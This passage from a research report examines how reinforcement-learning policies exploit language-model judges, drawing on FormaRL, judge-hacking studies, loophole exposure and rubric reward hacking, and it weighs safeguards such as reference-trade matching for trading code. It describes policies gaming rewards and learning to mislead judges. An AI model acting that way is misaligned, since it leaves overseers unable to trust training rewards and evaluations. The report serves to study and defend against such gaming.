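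Even with a small error rate, a judge becomes more likely to accept at least one wrong answer as the policy writes more answers to each problem. If all four answers in a *FormaRL* training group were incorrect altered statements of this kind, and the judge's errors were independent, DeepSeek-V3 would accept at least one of them 23% of the time. In a group of eight, it would do so 41% of the time. A wrongly accepted answer affects the update most when no other answer in the group earns a reward.

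To find out whether training had exploited the judge, Huang and colleagues reviewed by hand about 100 translations from each of two models: one trained with *FormaRL*, and RAutoformalizer, which had learned from example translations. The table shows the percentage of compiling translations that were faithful.

| Model | Manual review | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
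| RAutoformalizer | 25.0 | 37.4 | 12.4 |
| Trained with *FormaRL* | 38.8 | 50.4 | 11.6 |

The judge accepted more translations as faithful than the manual review did, by about the same margin for both models. If *FormaRL* had trained its model to pass the judge without translating faithfully, that gap should have been wider for the trained model. Instead, the trained model also did better in the manual review. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking.

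The comparison is not decisive, because a judge with fixed error rates should overrate a better model by less. A better model gives the judge fewer wrong translations to accept and more correct ones to reject. At the Qwen model's ProofNet error rates, the judge should overrate RAutoformalizer by 9.9 points and the trained model by 4.1. It overrated RAutoformalizer by 2.5 points more than expected and the trained model by 7.5 points more. With about 100 translations per model, the difference between those two excesses could easily be chance, but the review also could not have detected a small amount of exploitation.

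This comparison also used a different judge from the one that supplied most of the training reward. A separate test by Huang and colleagues partly fills that gap. Three judges graded translations by RAutoformalizer and by another model trained with *FormaRL*. On ProofNet, the trained model led by 12.1 percentage points with the Qwen model as judge, 10.5 with GPT-4o and 9.2 with DeepSeek-V3. If the trained model had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3, its lead should have been largest with that judge, but it was smallest. On textbook problems outside the training set, however, the lead was only 0.3 points with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 2.4 with the Qwen model.

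### What happens when policies train against a judge

Other experiments did find that policies learn to exploit the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no correct answer, much as the trading judge sees no reference program. Wang tested 12 pairings of a policy and a judge. The judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. With the weakest judges, accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 33% to 2%.

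As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller model showed no clear gain even in the control, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge.

In these runs, the error rate of the strongest judge in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also rose during training. It at first accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 22% of the larger one's, but late in training it accepted 47% and 54%. An error rate measured before training may therefore be far too low to use in the break-even condition. Wang prints one accepted answer in which every step is right except the final sum, an error similar to one misplaced stop in a trading program.

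Average accuracy is also a poor guide to which judge a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a policy on mathematics problems against judges that had the correct answer for comparison. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's answers correctly and another 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the worthless answers that this policy tended to write.

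Lyu and colleagues define an error's exposure as how often the starting policy makes that error multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and each time the policy first exploited the error with the highest exposure. The error with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six of the 12. All 12 runs involved hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

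The break-even condition covers whether a wrong output earns enough reward to be reinforced, and exposure also accounts for how often the policy writes that output. If a policy writes the crossover for 1% of RSI requests and the judge accepts 5% of those programs, only one RSI request in 2,000 produces a rewarded crossover. Silent failures have far higher exposure, since GPT-5.4-mini wrote them on 71% of the 200 tasks and the judge accepted every one it was given.

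Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 training steps unless they first made the worthless answers more common by adding them to the fine-tuning data. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also report evidence that rarity may protect a judge. They gave a judge a known preference unrelated to quality and tracked the reward with and without it. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the reward for quality stalled or fell. They suspect that this didn't happen in the other two because the policy rarely showed the preferred behaviour. In the six cases, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a short run without exploitation is weak evidence that a longer run will also avoid it.

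Stronger judges help, but policies can mislead them too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to follow general instructions. They used smaller judges for the reward and a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, to assess the results. When the smaller judges scored outputs directly, the reward rose but gpt-oss-120b's scores fell, whereas both rose when the judges reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies trained with reasoning judges had learned to mislead both gpt-oss-120b and the judge of a public benchmark. Agreement among several language models, such as the three that graded the *FormaRL* translations, is therefore weaker evidence than a manual review.

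None of these experiments used trading code. They show that a policy can learn to exploit a language-model judge, though *FormaRL* shows that a useful training run can end without clear signs of such exploitation.

### Safeguards for the judge

*FormaRL* removes comments and metadata from a translation before the judge reads it. There is stronger reason to do this with ordinary code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges on code in five programming languages and found that additions that don't change a program's behaviour can lead them to accept incorrect code. Attempts to correct this did not fully succeed.

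Comments and names can both influence a judge. A trainer can remove the comments from a trading program without affecting the backtest. The trainer could also replace class and variable names with neutral ones, though this would make the code harder for the judge to follow. Neither step helps with a misplaced stop, because that error is in the code itself.

A trainer can also block a known error with a fixed rule. Lyu and colleagues did this in four runs, and each time the policy then exploited a different error. A judge that reasons before giving a verdict is harder to mislead but needs a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many computing nodes for their reasoning judges as for training the policy.

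Researchers could also do a manual review, like the one in *FormaRL*, of the trading programs that the judge accepted before and during training. If the share of wrong programs grew, that would reveal exploitation even if nobody had anticipated its form.

### Rewarding agreement with a reference program

A trainer could replace the judge with MintEval's method and reward a program for making the same trades as a reference program. This would catch both the misplaced stop and the crossover submitted for an RSI request. It would miss a mistake only if the mistake changed no trades on the prices used, so the trainer would need price histories that trigger every rule in the request.

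The choice of score matters because giving credit for partial matches can again reward a template, such as a program that buys on the first day and never sells. If the reference program takes only long positions and is in the market 40% of the time, the two agree on 40% of active bars. The monthly calendar strategy holds the fund on all but about one of a month's 21 trading days, so buying and holding would have an ActionMatch of about 0.95 and wouldn't count as a silent failure.

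If ActionMatch were the reward, a weak model might score higher by buying and holding than by attempting the requested strategy. In MintEval, 60.1% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's programs ran, with an average ActionMatch of 0.172, or about 0.10 over all tasks if the failed programs score zero. Buying and holding would score higher than that on any buy-only strategy that is in the market more than about 10% of the time. MintEval also reports a stricter score that counts complete trades with the same direction, entry bar and exit bar. On that score, buying and holding would match none of the calendar strategy's monthly trades.

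As described earlier, a weak model rarely earns a strict all-or-nothing reward. On the 200-task subset, Claude Opus 5.5 reached an ActionMatch of 0.9 on 72.5% of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini on 23.5% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 2%. If a model succeeded 2% of the time on every task, 85% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

The method also needs a trustworthy reference program for every request, which is possible on a large scale if the requests are generated from the programs. *BacktestBench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 33,003 strategy programs for Chinese shares and had five language models describe them. It kept a description only if all four other models approved it, which left 18,246 items, 10,215 of them for training. In a manual check of 200 items, 97.5% of the descriptions were complete and 98.5% of the programs matched the trading rules. The benchmark grades a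 final answer, such as a strategy's return, but its programs could also supply reference trades.

Requests from forums don't come with a reference program, and many can be faithfully implemented in more than one way. QuantCode-Bench took 183 of its 400 tasks from Reddit. One of them asks for a strategy for SoFi shares on 15-minute bars, with a stop "roughly 1-2% from entry" and a default profit target of roughly 3–5%. The program may enter after a pullback followed by an upward reversal, or on a breakout from a flag pattern, but the request defines neither a reversal nor a flag. A program with a 1% stop and one with a 2% stop are both faithful, but after a fall of 1.5% only the first has sold. Comparing their trades with those of a single reference program would penalize one of them for a choice that the request left open.

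*ALPHAOPSBENCH* (2026) documents the same problem for strategies on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. Its 581 strategy descriptions often leave the threshold, position size or exit rule open, and a model given the same description several times fills these gaps in different ways. In the benchmark's historical tests, 99% of scheduled runs completed, but on 24 real strategies no program met its full standard for following the description.

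A trainer could write several references for a vague request and accept a match with any of them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The trainer could instead rewrite the post to fix every choice. Chernysh and colleagues already turned loosely worded posts into realistic requests for their fine-tuning data while keeping the underlying strategy. Fixing every number as well would make one reference sufficient, but the model would not be trained on vague requests, which are often harder for models. It would be more practical to compare trades on generated tasks and keep the judge for forum requests.

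No published training run appears to have used agreement with a reference program's trades as its reward. MintEval uses this agreement only to grade finished programs, and Chernysh and colleagues trained on validated code without reinforcement learning. *Backtrader-Bench* (2026) proposes, as future work, reinforcement learning on automatically graded multiple-choice questions about backtests, which would reward correct answers instead of matching trades. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that *FormaRL* could later use a formal equivalence test between Lean statements as its reward.
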